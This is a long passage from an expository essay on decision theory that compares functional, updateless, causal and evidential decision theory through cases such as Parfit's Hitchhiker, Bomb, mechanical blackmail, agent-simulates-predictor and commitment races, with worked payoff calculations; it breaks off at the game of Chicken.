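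Followers of FDT need not accept his description of the second case. They already take both boxes against a predictor who looks only at eye colour, and an observer who only checks for a lesion may be no different. This reply changes where the line falls but does not show that the line is less sharp.

Demski answers that every theory has such switching points. If one act is worth 0.999 and another is worth 1, a tiny change can reverse their order. We can see how far this answers MacAskill by supposing that the agent is unsure how the predictor works. With probability *w* the predictor models her procedure with 99% accuracy, and otherwise the forecast is independent of it. The advantage of taking one box is then

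$$w \times 980{,}000 - 1{,}000$$

dollars. Her choice switches when *w* is about one in a thousand, and near that point it hardly matters which option she takes. The jump in her behaviour is harmless because the value of each option changes gradually. If logical dependence were all or nothing, however, and she knew exactly how the predictor worked, the advantage could go from −$1,000 to $979,000 because of a trivial change in the predictor. FDT needs an account of partial dependence to avoid this.

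### Predictions about groups and predictions about persons

Neal's 2026 analysis gives a numerical example of the nationality predictor. Suppose 80% of people belong to a group in which only 5% take one box, and the other 20% belong to a group in which 55% do. A predictor who knows only a person's group can reach 77% accuracy for both one-boxers and two-boxers by randomizing some of her forecasts. That accuracy is more than enough for EDT to favour taking one box.

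In Neal's impersonal Newcomb problem, the predictor makes the same forecast for everybody. She observes a sample of the population to estimate how most people choose, and puts $1 million in everyone's closed box if the majority take one box. You know that either 80% or 20% of people take one box, and you think these are equally likely. If you regard yourself as typical, finding that you take one box makes you 80% confident that the million is there. EDT then values taking one box at $800,000 and taking both at $201,000.

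Yet the objection that two-boxers end up poorer doesn't apply in this problem, because if the million is there for anyone, it is there for everyone, and those who take both boxes always leave with $1,000 more than those who take one. Neal concludes that taking both is plainly right, and that the correlation between your choice and the money comes from whatever shaped both you and the people in the sample.

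Neal extends this reasoning to personal predictions with the example of a town of Norwegian and Italian settlers. The predictor is right 80% of the time, but you don't know whether she uses church membership, library records, restaurant bills or bowling scores. Neal argues that if you knew how these things were connected to your choice, you should take both boxes. Since this holds for every possible connection, he concludes that you should also take both when you don't know which one is real. A committed evidential theorist can reject the last step, because learning the connection changes what your choice is evidence of.

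If Neal is right, FDT answers MacAskill's nationality predictor correctly. But the impersonal problem also shows how much FDT depends on knowing who shares one's procedure. A follower of FDT should take one box if most of the population also follows it, because the procedure's output then decides what the majority does, but she should take both if hardly anyone else follows it. In a real town, people reason in partly similar ways, and FDT has no settled answer until someone specifies how similar their reasoning must be to count as the same procedure.

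Neal argues for taking one box against a near-perfect predictor because the chooser might herself be the simulation. This argument requires neither FDT nor logical counterfactuals. Suppose she thinks she is equally likely to be real or simulated, and wants the real person to be rich in either case. Taking one box costs $1,000 if she is real and gains $1,000,000 if she is simulated, so under CDT its expected value is $499,500 higher than that of taking both.

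The same reasoning could lead a traveller who follows causal decision theory to pay. If he thinks there is more than about one chance in a thousand that he is a simulation in the driver's forecast, and he cares about the man in the desert, paying has better expected effects. But Parfit's driver only notices a blush and doesn't simulate a conscious man at a cash machine, so a traveller who knows how she works can be sure that he is real.

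### Infra-Bayesian agents

*Infra-Bayesianism*, a theory of learning and choice that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel have developed since 2020, instead describes agents that don't need a complete model of the world, which would have to include the agent itself. Where an agent has no good basis for assigning probabilities, it keeps a set of hypotheses and judges each policy by the worst result that any of them allows. A hypothesis can also specify how the environment responds to each policy. The agent can then work out what would happen under a policy of refusing to pay, without supposing that its own algorithm had chosen differently.

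The infra-Bayesian method of learning from observations also suits the desert case. When an observation rules out some possibilities, the agent keeps their value as a fixed amount in its evaluation of each policy. With the usual figures, a traveller who reaches town still adds −$10,000 to the value of paying, for the 1% of cases where the driver leaves a payer behind, and −$990,000 to the value of refusing. Including what happens in town, the totals are −$10,990 for paying and −$990,000 for refusing, the same as before the ride. He therefore still pays, as long as any later rescaling treats the two policies alike.

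Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built a first working version for simple one-step problems. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the open box holds $1 and the closed box holds $10 or nothing. The agent chooses a probability *p* of taking one box. A predictor of accuracy *α* reads this policy and forecasts one-boxing with probability *p*(2*α* − 1) + (1 − *α*). The expected payoff is therefore

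$$10\,[\,p(2\alpha - 1) + (1 - \alpha)\,] + (1 - p)$$

which rises with *p* if *α* is above 0.55 and falls if it is below. The agent took one box above this accuracy and both boxes below it, which was the best policy in each case.

The researchers gave the agent the payoffs, the predictor's accuracy, and the rule connecting its policy to the forecast. It had nothing to learn, and an ordinary agent that used the same formula to choose a policy would have done equally well. The experiment shows that the agent can use a dependence between policy and prediction once someone has described it but, like FDT, doesn't explain how an agent could discover that dependence.

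The group's other tests concerned caution. In one, the agent chose repeatedly between two gambles, one that succeeded 70% of the time and one that succeeded 30% of the time. In risky worlds, the better gamble also carried a small chance of losing 1,000. When 99% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent had this loss in 4% of runs, compared with 65% for a standard Bayesian agent that initially believed only 1% of worlds were risky. A standard agent with accurate beliefs did as well as the infra-Bayesian one. When 99% of worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution typically left it 39.6 points short of the best possible score, compared with 0.4 for a standard agent with accurate beliefs.

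## Objections from known losses and the dispute over which theory does better

Even if someone solved the problem of logical counterfactuals, so that FDT gave a definite answer in every case, many philosophers would still reject it because of the answers it gives. A follower of FDT sometimes chooses an act that he knows will leave him worse off than another act open to him. The traveller does this when he pays the $1,000 in town, but few people find that shocking, because the sum is small and the driver has saved his life. Critics have devised cases in which the known loss is far greater and nobody gains from it.

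### A visible bomb

The best-known of these cases is Bomb, from MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. You face two open boxes and must take one. The left box contains a live bomb, and if you take it you will burn slowly to death. The right box is empty, but taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated you to predict which box you would take. She put a bomb in the left box if she predicted that you would take the right one, and otherwise left it empty. Her predictions are wrong once in a trillion trillion times. She left a note explaining that she predicted you would take the right box, so she put the bomb in the left. You have a happy life, but you are the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict your actions again.

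Followers of CDT and EDT pay the $100 and live. A follower of FDT takes the left box and burns to death. To see why, let *L* be the value you place on your life in dollars, and let *ε* be the predictor's error rate, which is 10⁻²⁴. If your procedure returns "left" when you see a bomb, the predictor almost certainly foresaw this and left the box empty, so you lose nothing. You die only if she made a mistake. If your procedure returns "right", she almost certainly foresaw that too, and you pay $100. If she was wrong, you find the left box empty and take it for free. The expected losses are

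$$\text{Left: } \varepsilon L \qquad\qquad \text{Right: } 100\,(1-\varepsilon)$$

Left is better unless *L* is more than about $10²⁶, roughly a trillion times the world's annual economic output. The case doesn't need such an accurate predictor. If you value your life at $1,000,000, as the traveller does, FDT favours the left box whenever the predictor's error rate is below about one in 10,000.

MacAskill says that this breaks a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs: if you are certain what state the world is in and how much utility each act would give you, you should choose the act that gives you the most. He thinks any plausible decision theory must respect this principle, because expected utility is only needed when there is uncertainty. A critic might object that nobody should be completely certain what is in a box. MacAskill replies that people are certain of whatever counts as their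 evidence, and that a similar principle for near-certainty would work just as well.

Guaranteed Payoffs is more modest than the causal theorist's argument that refusing to pay the driver dominates paying, because it applies only when you know what each act would bring. You can therefore accept it and still take one box in the ordinary Newcomb's problem. But you then have to accept that if you looked inside the closed box first, you should take both boxes whatever you saw. One-boxers who find that uncomfortable have a reason to doubt the principle.

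### Replies to Bomb

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher who replied to MacAskill in the comments, points out that the traveller also violates Guaranteed Payoffs when he pays, because he is certain he is safe and would be better off keeping his money. Anyone who thinks the traveller should pay has therefore already rejected the principle. MacAskill can keep it by answering that the traveller shouldn't pay.

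A MIRI employee who writes as Vaniver objects to Guaranteed Payoffs with a simple bet. A good predictor offers to bet $2 against your $1 on a fair coin. If you win, the predictor pays only if it expects that you would have paid if you had lost. Once you have lost, Guaranteed Payoffs requires you to back out. People who would back out never collect their winnings, so they miss the 50 cents a bet that people who would pay gain on average. The bet has the same structure as counterfactual mugging, but it is familiar and the stakes are low, so paying seems less strange.

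The horror of the bomb may also distort people's judgement. Another commenter suggests replacing it with a $1,000 fine and making the predictor less accurate. If the predictor is wrong 1% of the time, a policy of taking the left box costs $10 on average and a policy of taking the right box costs $99. A follower of FDT who sees the fine in the left box still takes that box, and loses $900 more than necessary. This seems less mad than choosing to burn to death, and much more like paying the driver. But the change answers only part of the objection, because MacAskill's point was that you can see what will happen, however bad it is.

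Demski rejects MacAskill's starting point. He thinks a decision problem should specify how agents come to be in it, which he calls the problem's "construction", and that we should judge agents by how well they do across everything the construction could lead to. Under MacAskill's construction, the odds are a trillion trillion to one that someone who would take the left box does better than someone who would take the right. Demski compares a person who complains about the rare case where the left-taker does worse to a gambler who accepts a bet at those odds, loses, and then calls the bet irrational.

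The comparison is imperfect because the gambler has already placed his bet and you have not yet taken a box. A gambler who could withdraw his stake after seeing the dice would do so. Demski could answer that the predictor would have foreseen your withdrawal, so you would never have had such good odds. He and MacAskill disagree about whether that matters once you can see the bomb.

MacAskill also doubts that we should judge choices by earlier beliefs at all. Suppose you used to think you preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus, but then tasted both and found you prefer hummus. By your earlier beliefs, avocado looks better, yet you should obviously eat the hummus. Demski replies that this confuses acts with policies. Even by your earlier beliefs, a policy of eating whichever sandwich you turn out to prefer is better than a policy of always eating avocado. Because the sandwiches don't depend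 on a prediction of your choice, following the best policy gives the same result as updating on what you have learned.

Wei Dai questions whether MacAskill has described the case fully, because the right choice under UDT depends on what the simulated version of you saw. If it saw an empty left box, it took that box because doing so was free. The predictor's forecast then doesn't depend on what you would do on seeing a bomb, so a follower of UDT who sees one should conclude that the predictor has made a mistake and take the right box. MacAskill's objection works only if the simulation also saw a bomb.

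But in that version you can't be certain that you are the real person. Armstrong says you are almost certainly a simulation, which is correct if you would take the left box. The simulated version of someone who would take it always sees a bomb, while the real one sees a bomb once in a trillion trillion times. Guaranteed Payoffs then doesn't apply, because you don't know what taking the left box would do.

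Dai nevertheless thinks that a form of the objection succeeds for people who care only about themselves. Such a person can reason that if he is a simulation, he will vanish as soon as he chooses, so nothing he does matters to him. If he is real, the left box will kill him. He should therefore take the right one. UDT cannot represent this kind of selfishness, because it ranks whole histories of the world without marking which person in them is "me". When another commenter pointed out that even a selfish person would want to commit to taking the left box before opening his eyes, Dai replied that the person could say he had made no such commitment, and Dai wasn't sure how to answer that.

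MacAskill could also avoid the complication by supposing that the predictor worked out your choice without simulating you. Armstrong agrees that you should then take the right box. His view departs from FDT as Yudkowsky and Soares present it, because they hold that an accurate model creates the same dependence as a simulation.

### Cutting off a leg

The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, describes a case in which the loss isn't a rare accident. Everyone in the world falls into a deep sleep. A predictor simulates you to find out whether you would painfully cut off your own leg, for no benefit, thirty years after waking. It wakes you if it predicts that you would, and otherwise lets you sleep. The predictor is right 99.9% of the time, and waking up is very good for you.

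Thirty years later, a follower of FDT cuts off her leg. Defenders of FDT have told Bentham's Bulldog that burning to death in Bomb isn't "for no benefit", because you are better off if your decision algorithm is disposed to choose it. The blogger answers that when you act, you already know the act will bring no benefit. The same is true when she picks up the knife, since she is already awake.

Demski's comparison with the unlucky gambler doesn't help here, because people who would take the left box in Bomb almost never find a bomb in it, while nearly everyone who would cut off a leg wakes up and has to do it. The leg case has the same structure as Parfit's Hitchhiker, with a larger sacrifice and a thirty-year delay, so someone who would pay the driver but keep the leg can't object to that structure. If waking is worth $1,000,000 to you, FDT favours cutting off the leg as long as keeping it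 is worth less than about $999,000. The leg may only make the sacrifice more vivid, but the case shows how much a follower of FDT could have to give up long after receiving the benefit.

### Blackmail by an imperfect predictor

Critics disagree with Yudkowsky and Soares just as sharply about blackmail. In a case that Yudkowsky and Soares call mechanical blackmail, a fallible blackmailer can run a program that will publish information costing her and the victim $1,000,000 each unless the victim pays her $1,000 in time. She can't stop the program once it is running, so she starts it only if she is quite sure that the victim will pay.

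Suppose that she always recognizes a victim who would pay, but has a probability *e* of wrongly expecting payment from one who would refuse. A policy of paying costs $1,000. A policy of refusing costs 1,000,000 × *e* on average, so it is better whenever *e* is below 0.1%:

| How often she wrongly expects a refuser to pay | Average loss from refusing | Better policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.011% | $110 | Refuse |
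| 0.09% | $900 | Refuse |
| 0.1% | $1,000 | Neither |
| 0.11% | $1,100 | Pay |

The first row shows why the 0.011% that Yudkowsky and Soares print for a case of paying must be a slip.

If the blackmailer also overlooks some victims who would pay, refusing is better when she threatens refusers less than a thousandth as often as she threatens payers. If she threatens everyone, whatever she expects them to do, a follower of FDT pays, so FDT isn't a rule against giving in to threats.

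Suppose a million people each have a blackmailer like this, with an error rate of 0.09%. If they would all pay, they lose $1 billion between them. If they would all refuse, 900 of them are threatened anyway and lose $1,000,000 each, for a total of $900 million. Refusing saves the group $100 million but ruins 900 people, each of whom could have avoided this by paying $1,000.

Schwarz thinks those 900 people should obviously pay. In his version, the blackmailer is extremely reliable but not infallible, the demand is only $1, and the victim knows he will never face a similar situation again. Schwarz doesn't see why it matters that someone who refused would probably have received no threat, since the threat has already arrived and the victim can no longer avoid it. If exposure would cost the victim $1,000,000, FDT favours refusing the $1 demand only if the blackmailer wrongly threatens fewer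 than one refuser in a million.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer that it is advantageous to be the kind of agent who refuses. They admit that refusing after receiving the demand is odd, and that enough odd results might lead us to expect FDT to fail in some fair test nobody has thought of yet. Schwarz calls the refusal insane, but grants that neither he nor they can prove their judgement from neutral premises.

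In the comments to his essay, Schwarz discusses a reply from the forum LessWrong, according to which the victim of the threat may be hypothetical and his decision determines whether he is real. Schwarz answers that he is sure he is real and that nothing he could do would make him hypothetical. The disagreement is the same as in Bomb. If the victim is entitled to take his own existence and the threat for granted, he should pay.

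### Procreation

Yudkowsky and Soares usually defend these losses by saying that followers of FDT do better overall. Schwarz describes a case in which followers of FDT seem to do worse. A man is deciding whether to have children, and knows that having them would make his life miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced exactly the same choice and followed FDT. He would rather exist miserably than not exist.

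If FDT favoured childlessness, the man's father would probably have had no children, and the man wouldn't exist. So under FDT he should have children. Suppose, for illustration, that a childless life is worth 100 to him, a miserable life with children 40, and never existing 0. Let *p* be the probability that his father's choice depended on FDT in this way. Having children is then worth 40 and not having them is worth 100 × (1 − *p*), so a follower of FDT has children if *p* is above 60%. A follower of CDT who exists stays childless and has the better life.

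In the comments, a reader objects that if every ancestor faced the same choice, each had children only because his own father would otherwise have had none, so nothing explains how the line began. Schwarz replies that he never meant the connection between the generations to be perfect. The example only requires the man to think that his father probably reasoned as he does.

In the desert, the driver responds to the traveller's own disposition, so the traveller would benefit from being someone who pays. The father didn't predict what his son would do, and the son's disposition had no influence on whether he was born. The son would do best to follow CDT himself and have a father who followed FDT. A son who follows FDT can't aim for this combination, because he treats his own choice and his father's as outputs of the same procedure.

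### What "does better" measures

MacAskill complains that Yudkowsky and Soares don't settle on a single measure of success. They sometimes mean how much utility an agent would get on average by facing one problem repeatedly, and sometimes how much followers of a theory get over their lives. At other times they include what an agent would get in situations that she knows she isn't in. Much of the dispute comes from comparing different things:

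| Case | The act, once the agent is in the situation | The agent's own disposition | The theory, if everyone making the choice follows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desert, with a 99% accurate driver | CDT, by $1,000 | FDT, by $979,010 | FDT, by $979,010 |
| Blackmail, with a 0.09% error rate | CDT, by $999,000 | FDT, by $100 | FDT, by $100 |
| Bomb | CDT, by the value of a life minus $100 | FDT, by almost $100 | FDT, by almost $100 |
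| Procreation, with *p* = 1 | CDT, by 60 | CDT, by 60 | FDT, by 40, for the son |

The middle two columns differ because an agent's disposition affects which situations she gets into. Schwarz accepts that counting such effects makes sense if they really are consequences of the agent's own disposition. He imagines an engineer who wants to build an agent that gets as much utility as possible over its lifetime. Even this engineer might not choose FDT, since somebody might punish agents for following it. The engineer would also ignore what other people do because they follow the same theory, but Procreation shows that FDT takes this into account.

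In his comments, Schwarz grants that selfish followers of FDT often do better on average across a population. He prefers to ask which theory gives better results across a wide range of decision problems, however they arose. He thinks selfish followers of CDT generally do better on that test, though he can't prove it is the right one. Neither his test nor Demski's is neutral. Schwarz's favors CDT because, like CDT, it takes each situation as given, while Demski's favors UDT because it starts from the prior.

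Yudkowsky and Soares also appeal to what we would want for people we love. They say it would be great news to hear that a beloved daughter follows FDT, and that it would be strange to hide textbooks on the correct theory from her for her own good. MacAskill says the theory he would want his daughter to follow depends on what the world is like. He would hope she follows EDT if she might have a gene that causes cancer, but CDT if she faced Newcomb's problem and he could already see what was in the closed box.

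A commenter objects that the gene example makes no sense, because the daughter's decision theory makes no difference to her health once it is settled whether she has the gene. This seems right if the question is which theory would benefit her. Learning that she follows EDT might be good news about her genes, but it wouldn't help her. What we would like to hear about someone can differ from what would be good for them, just as EDT can differ from CDT, so the daughter doesn't provide a neutral test either.

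MacAskill adds that the best procedure for a person to run probably isn't any of these theories. Nobody can work out the expected utility of every act, so a real person does better with rough rules. He compares this to chess, where checkmate is the standard for winning, but rules of thumb help people win, such as not bringing the queen out too early. Demski replies that we can avoid this problem by asking which output would be best for one particular input, rather than which complete procedure a person should run.

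### Fair problems

Yudkowsky and Soares claim only that FDT does better in fair problems, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in the problem at hand. In a footnote, they explain why this definition is inadequate, using the case of someone who has a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anyone who makes the same choice as the copy. The FDT agent always loses, because she and the copy choose alike, while agents who follow CDT or EDT may choose differently and escape punishment. The informal definition seems to count this problem as fair, because the punishment depends only on which act a person performs.

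Yudkowsky and Soares think the problem is intuitively unfair to the FDT follower. They would compare her result with that of a CDT follower who has to act differently from a copy of himself. But they don't know a principled way to turn a problem that is unfair to one theory into the matching problem for another, or whether a match always exists. Until someone finds such a method, fairness can't settle which theory is best, because people have to rely on intuition to decide which losses count.

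Schwarz also objects that the phrase "depends only on her behaviour" can be read in different ways. Evidential theorists can read it as evidential dependence, and by that standard EDT often does better than FDT. Causal theorists can say that Newcomb's problem isn't fair, because the outcome also depends on what is already in the closed box, which the agent can't control. Schwarz grants that on one reading followers of FDT do better in many fair problems, but he thinks that reading is tailored to FDT.

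Demski agrees that the paper should have given a precise setting in which FDT is optimal. He suggests single-player games, drawn as trees of possible moves, in which the best strategy is the one with the highest expected utility from the start. Such a tree cannot represent a reward for following a particular theory, so fairness needs no separate definition. UDT picks the best strategy for the whole tree, while CDT also requires the best choice from each point onwards. This makes the claim precise, but a causal theorist will deny that an agent at the end of the game should still judge a strategy by its value at the start. Demski notes that the setting also leaves out games with several players and uncertainty about logic.

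### Imposing a theory on a population

Arvid Sjölander's *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* gives a more explicit measure. He imagines a policy-maker who could get a whole population to follow one decision theory, perhaps through education. The score of a theory *d* is *E*(*U*(*d*)), the average utility people would have if the policy-maker imposed it on everyone.

Sjölander's main results assume that agents have correct beliefs about whatever their theory requires them to consider, and that a theory affects people's utility only through the acts they choose. Under these assumptions, CDT scores at least as well as EDT, and Sjölander's own proposal, personal decision theory, scores at least as well as any theory. Followers of personal decision theory each choose the act that would be best for them personally, whereas he defines CDT as choosing the act with the best average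 effect in the population.

Suppose that smoking would be good for 60% of people and bad for the rest, and that each person gets 1 for making the choice that suits them and 0 otherwise. On Sjölander's definition, followers of CDT all smoke, for an average of 0.6. Followers of personal decision theory smoke only if it suits them, for an average of 1. This isn't very surprising, because under the first assumption they know exactly what each act would do to them. Many causal theorists would also say that agents who follow CDT already use what they know about themselves.

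Newcomb's problem breaks the second assumption. The predictor may detect signs of a person's theory, so the theory can affect what is in the closed box as well as which boxes the person takes. Sjölander calls the small sum *x* and the large one *z*. He defines Δ as the increase in the probability that the predictor forecasts two-boxing when the population follows CDT instead of EDT. If followers of EDT take one box, CDT scores higher when

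$$\Delta < \frac{x}{z}$$

With the usual sums, the threshold is a tenth of a percentage point. If the switch to CDT raises the probability from 1% to 99%, EDT wins by $979,000. If the predictor can't detect the change, CDT wins by $1,000. Sjölander doesn't score FDT, but he assumes that theories that lead everyone to the same act receive the same predictions, so any theory whose followers all take one box would tie with EDT.

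We can score the desert case in the same way. If a policy-maker teaches people to pay the driver before they meet him, and this raises their chance of rescue from 1% to 99%, those people gain an average of $979,010 each. But if the driver relies on scans made the week before the lessons, teaching people to pay can't get them more rides and only costs them money. In Bomb, a policy-maker who begins after the predictor has died would also do better to teach people to take the right box.

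Sjölander's measure is therefore objective once we specify when the policy-maker acts, but it isn't neutral between CDT and FDT. It counts only the effects of imposing a theory, which is how a follower of CDT would judge a change to his own decision theory. So the measure also favours policies like those of the son of CDT when a prediction is based on information from before the change.

### Acts and commitments

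If the theories do well by different measures, perhaps they answer different questions. MacAskill says that CDT and EDT assess acts, while FDT seems to assess procedures for making decisions. He suggests using CDT to assess both, along with characters, rules and anything else we can evaluate. On this view, which he calls global CDT, the traveller should refuse to pay, but he should also be the sort of person who pays. MacAskill doesn't call this "rational irrationality", because the disposition to pay is rational and only the act of paying is irrational.

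We could go further and treat FDT as a theory of commitment. We would then use CDT to judge which act is best now, and FDT to judge what it would have been good to bind ourselves to do. Someone who took the left box in Bomb would be honouring a commitment, and would not have to claim that burning to death was the best act available. Both sides already agree that the traveller would benefit from being someone who pays a driver who reads faces, and that he should bind himself to pay if he can. If they also agreed about everything he should do, they would disagree only about the word "rational".

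Global CDT and FDT sometimes differ on what sort of agent to be, as well as on what to do. Global CDT judges a disposition by what having it would cause, so it favours refusing to pay a driver who relies on last week's scan and giving in to retro-blackmail, while FDT favours the opposite in both cases. If the predictor in Bomb died before you were born, no disposition you adopted could have changed her forecast, so global CDT favours being a person who takes the right box, while FDT favours being one who takes the left.

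If we treat FDT as a theory of commitment, we must also say when the agent commits. Someone who could bind himself before learning anything about the bomb would choose the left box, while someone who could bind himself only after reading the note would choose the right. CDT's simple answer is that an agent can bind himself only from now on. A defender of FDT needs a reason to use an earlier point of view, even when the agent never occupied it.

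Demski doesn't think separating acts from dispositions answers the argument for FDT. In his reply to MacAskill, he says the best procedures should follow the best policies, and the best policies should lead to the best acts. He also points out that CDT and EDT would often have their followers switch to FDT for later problems, while FDT would have its followers keep it. This overstates how far CDT favours FDT, because a follower of CDT who could choose any successor would choose one that makes an exception for predictions based on information from before the switch. MacAskill can also reject the demand that the best procedures, policies and acts match, since a good rule for playing chess sometimes recommends a bad move.

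Even in the ordinary desert case, a traveller may reach town without having committed to anything. A theory of commitment may imply that he would have done well to bind himself to pay, but he also needs to know whether that is a reason to pay now. Meacham and the defenders of FDT think it is, while Parfit and MacAskill disagree. If it is a reason, the theory of commitment is also a theory of which acts to choose, and it conflicts with CDT after all.

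## Limits among other strategic agents and under uncertainty about logic

The driver in the desert rescues anyone she expects to pay, so a traveller who follows FDT or UDT can work out how she would respond to each of his policies and choose the one with the best result. This is much harder when the other party is also choosing a policy and takes the agent's way of reasoning into account. It is also harder when the agent can calculate the prediction for itself, because the prediction then looks like a fact that no choice could change.

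### The demand game

In 2011 the forum writer Vladimir Slepnev described a game in which a UDT agent loses to a person who understands it only roughly. As Soares and Fallenstein retell it, each player writes down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number they wrote, in dollars. Otherwise, both get nothing. The agent can simulate the person perfectly, while the person has only heard that UDT is a very powerful predictor.

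She decides to write 9, expecting the agent to foresee this and make the best of it. The agent simulates her, finds the 9, and has these options:

| The agent writes | The agent gets | The person gets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $9 |
| 1 | $1 | $9 |
| 2 or more | $0 | $0 |

The agent writes 1. She was also right not to ask for 10, because the agent would then get nothing no matter what it wrote, so it would have no reason to choose 0.

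An agent running the proof-searching version of UDT can prove that she writes 9 just by working through her reasoning, and then that writing 5 would get it nothing. If she had thought the agent would write 5 no matter what, she would have written 5 too, but the agent never considers this because it treats her 9 as fixed.

Soares and Fallenstein compare her position to a "first mover advantage" and find it unsatisfactory that greater predictive power can harm an agent. The same power would earn the agent $7 against someone who wrote 3 out of modesty. It harms the agent here only because she knows about it and relies on it. An agent that couldn't simulate her might well get $5, since she would have no reason to expect it to give way.

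The agent could protect itself by sometimes refusing. Suppose that when it foresees a 9, it writes 1 half the time and 5 otherwise. She would then expect $4.50 from writing 9 and $5 from writing 5. Writing 9 is the worse choice for her whenever the chance of acceptance is below five ninths. A commenter on Martín Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024) recommends this kind of response to bullies in general. But it works only on people who take it into account. Against someone who writes 9 regardless, the agent averages 50 cents instead of a dollar. So whether UDT favours the policy depends on what sort of opponents the agent expected to meet.

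### An agent that can simulate its predictor

Slepnev presented his game as an example of a wider problem called "agent simulates predictor". In the version based on Newcomb's problem, the predictor relies on a general understanding of the agent's decision theory and of how much it can compute, rather than simulating it in detail. The agent follows UDT and has enough computing power to work through all of her reasoning before it chooses.

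Once the agent has done so, it knows what is in the closed box. Taking both boxes then brings $1,000 more whether the closed box is full or empty, so the agent takes both. The predictor can see this without simulating anything, so she leaves the box empty and the agent gets $1,000.

Two proof-searching programs make the problem precise. The agent searches without limit for proofs in Peano arithmetic. The predictor considers only proofs up to a certain length, but it uses standard set theory, which is a stronger system. Because the predictor's search is finite, Peano arithmetic can prove its outcome by tracing every step. The agent therefore proves what the prediction was and takes both boxes. The predictor's stronger axioms allow it to prove in advance that the agent will do this.

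If the two programs swap methods, the agent has only short proofs in set theory, and the predictor searches Peano arithmetic without limit. The agent can't trace her search, but it can prove that she will correctly predict whatever it does. It therefore proves that taking one box leads to $1,000,000, so it takes one box and earns $999,000 more than before, even though it knows less about the contents of the box.

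To get the million in the original version, the agent would have to ignore a fact it has proved. This is more than UDT requires of the traveller, whose policy can assign an act to the sight of the town because that sight is an input. The result of a calculation is part of the reasoning that ranks the policies, rather than an input to them.

An agent could let an earlier stage of its own reasoning choose the policy. If it gets its probabilities for mathematical statements from a logical inductor, an early stage may have learned that the predictor is usually right before working out this particular prediction. Under that stage's probabilities, the box is more likely to be full if the agent takes only that box. This method still requires a choice of how early the stage should be.

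The ordinary desert case mostly avoids this problem. The driver's forecast depends on the traveller's face, and his face depends on what he expects to do, so he can't work out her forecast before he has worked out what he will do. The problem could arise if she used a checklist that he could apply to himself at the roadside. He might calculate that he passes, treat the rescue as settled, and plan to keep his money, although a good checklist would fail people who reason that way.

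### A digit of pi in place of a coin

Soto describes a version of counterfactual mugging that replaces the coin with a mathematical fact, whether the trillionth digit of pi is odd or even. Omega must not pick a digit it already knows to be unfavourable, so it might ask you for a random number before you know what the game is.

Suppose the stakes are the same as before, so Omega asks for $100 if the digit is odd and, if it is even, gives $10,000 to people who would have paid. Someone who doesn't know the digit gives odd and even a probability of one half each, so a policy of paying has an expected value of $4,950, as with the coin. Slepnev's *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012) considers someone who must write a decision algorithm before learning the digit. That person would probably want the algorithm to pay later, even after seeing a proof that the digit is odd. Decision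 theorists call this *logical updatelessness*, because the agent sets aside what it has calculated as well as what it has observed.

Paying is harder to defend here than with a coin. Someone who pays after tails can at least say that the coin might have landed heads, but paying after working out that the digit is odd would only benefit a world in which mathematics is different.

A commenter on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* argues that the problem isn't well defined if the agent checks the digit. If the digit is even, Omega has to work out whether you would have paid if it had been odd and you had verified this. But you couldn't have verified it, because a correct check would have shown that the digit is even. Omega could instead ask what you would do if your check had malfunctioned, but then you would have to doubt your own reasoning whenever you face the request. The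 driver avoids a similar difficulty by predicting how the traveller's procedure responds to the input "in town". This approach helps less here, because an agent that can redo the calculation would notice that its input was false.

### Which state of ignorance should decide

Dai's *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* (2012) raises the stakes. One agent wants only paperclips and another wants only staples. Omega has given one of them control of the universe, according to the millionth digit of pi:

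| The digit | Who gets control | Paperclips it could make | Staples it could make |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd | The paperclip agent | 10¹⁰ | 10²⁰ |
| Even | The staples agent | 10²⁰ | 10¹⁰ |

The paperclip agent has checked that the digit is odd, and the staples agent now asks it to hand over control. The staples agent points out that both would have welcomed a deal to swap before they knew the digit, because each would have had a 50% chance of getting 10²⁰ of what it wants instead of a 50% chance of getting 10¹⁰. If the paperclip agent keeps to the deal it would have made, there will be no paperclips.

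Dai asks how far this principle goes. An agent that knows the first digit of pi is odd could also ask what deal it would have made before it knew that.

The case for an early state is the same as the case for UDT in general. If the paperclip agent could have rewritten itself before it calculated the digit, it would have made itself hand over control, so an agent that would refuse has a reason to commit itself beforehand. An earlier starting point also lets an agent gain from deals with more agents and do well against more predictors, including those that predict what it would do before it had thought for long.

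But an agent in a very early state of knowledge judges policies poorly. If it doesn't know that pi begins with 3, it probably doesn't know much else about arithmetic, and may badly misjudge what its policies would lead to. One could also say that the paperclip agent no longer needs the deal. The swap appealed to both sides only while either might turn out to be the one without control.

A commenter on Soto's post would draw the line between observation and calculation. The agent would set aside what it observes but use everything it works out. It would then never have a reason to avoid thinking clearly. The table compares this with the alternatives:

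| | Desert | Agent simulates predictor | Mugging with a digit of pi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses everything it knows | Refuses to pay | Takes both boxes | Refuses to pay |
| Sets aside observations only | Pays | Takes both boxes | Refuses to pay |
| Also sets aside later calculations | Pays | Takes one box, if its early state trusts the predictor | Pays |

The commenter accepts the losses in the middle row because the consequences of ignoring calculations seemed horrifying. Soto answers that no sharp line separates observation from calculation. Reading a digit off a calculator, for instance, seems to be a bit of both. He also worries that agents who ignore calculations could exploit those who don't. Neither objection matters much to the traveller, because seeing the town is plainly an observation and he can decide to pay the driver without taking any view about pi.

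### Commitment races

Two agents who can both make commitments may compete to do so first. *The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes how this could end badly for agents who choose only by the expected consequences of their acts. Such agents are "bullies", because they threaten anyone likely to give in, and "cowards", because they give in to any credible threat.

The usual illustration is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and each can swerve or dare the other to. The table gives your payoffs, and the other driver's are the mirror image:

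| | The other driver swerves | The other driver dares |
|---|---|---|
| You swerve | −0.5 | −1 |
| You dare | 0 | −10 |

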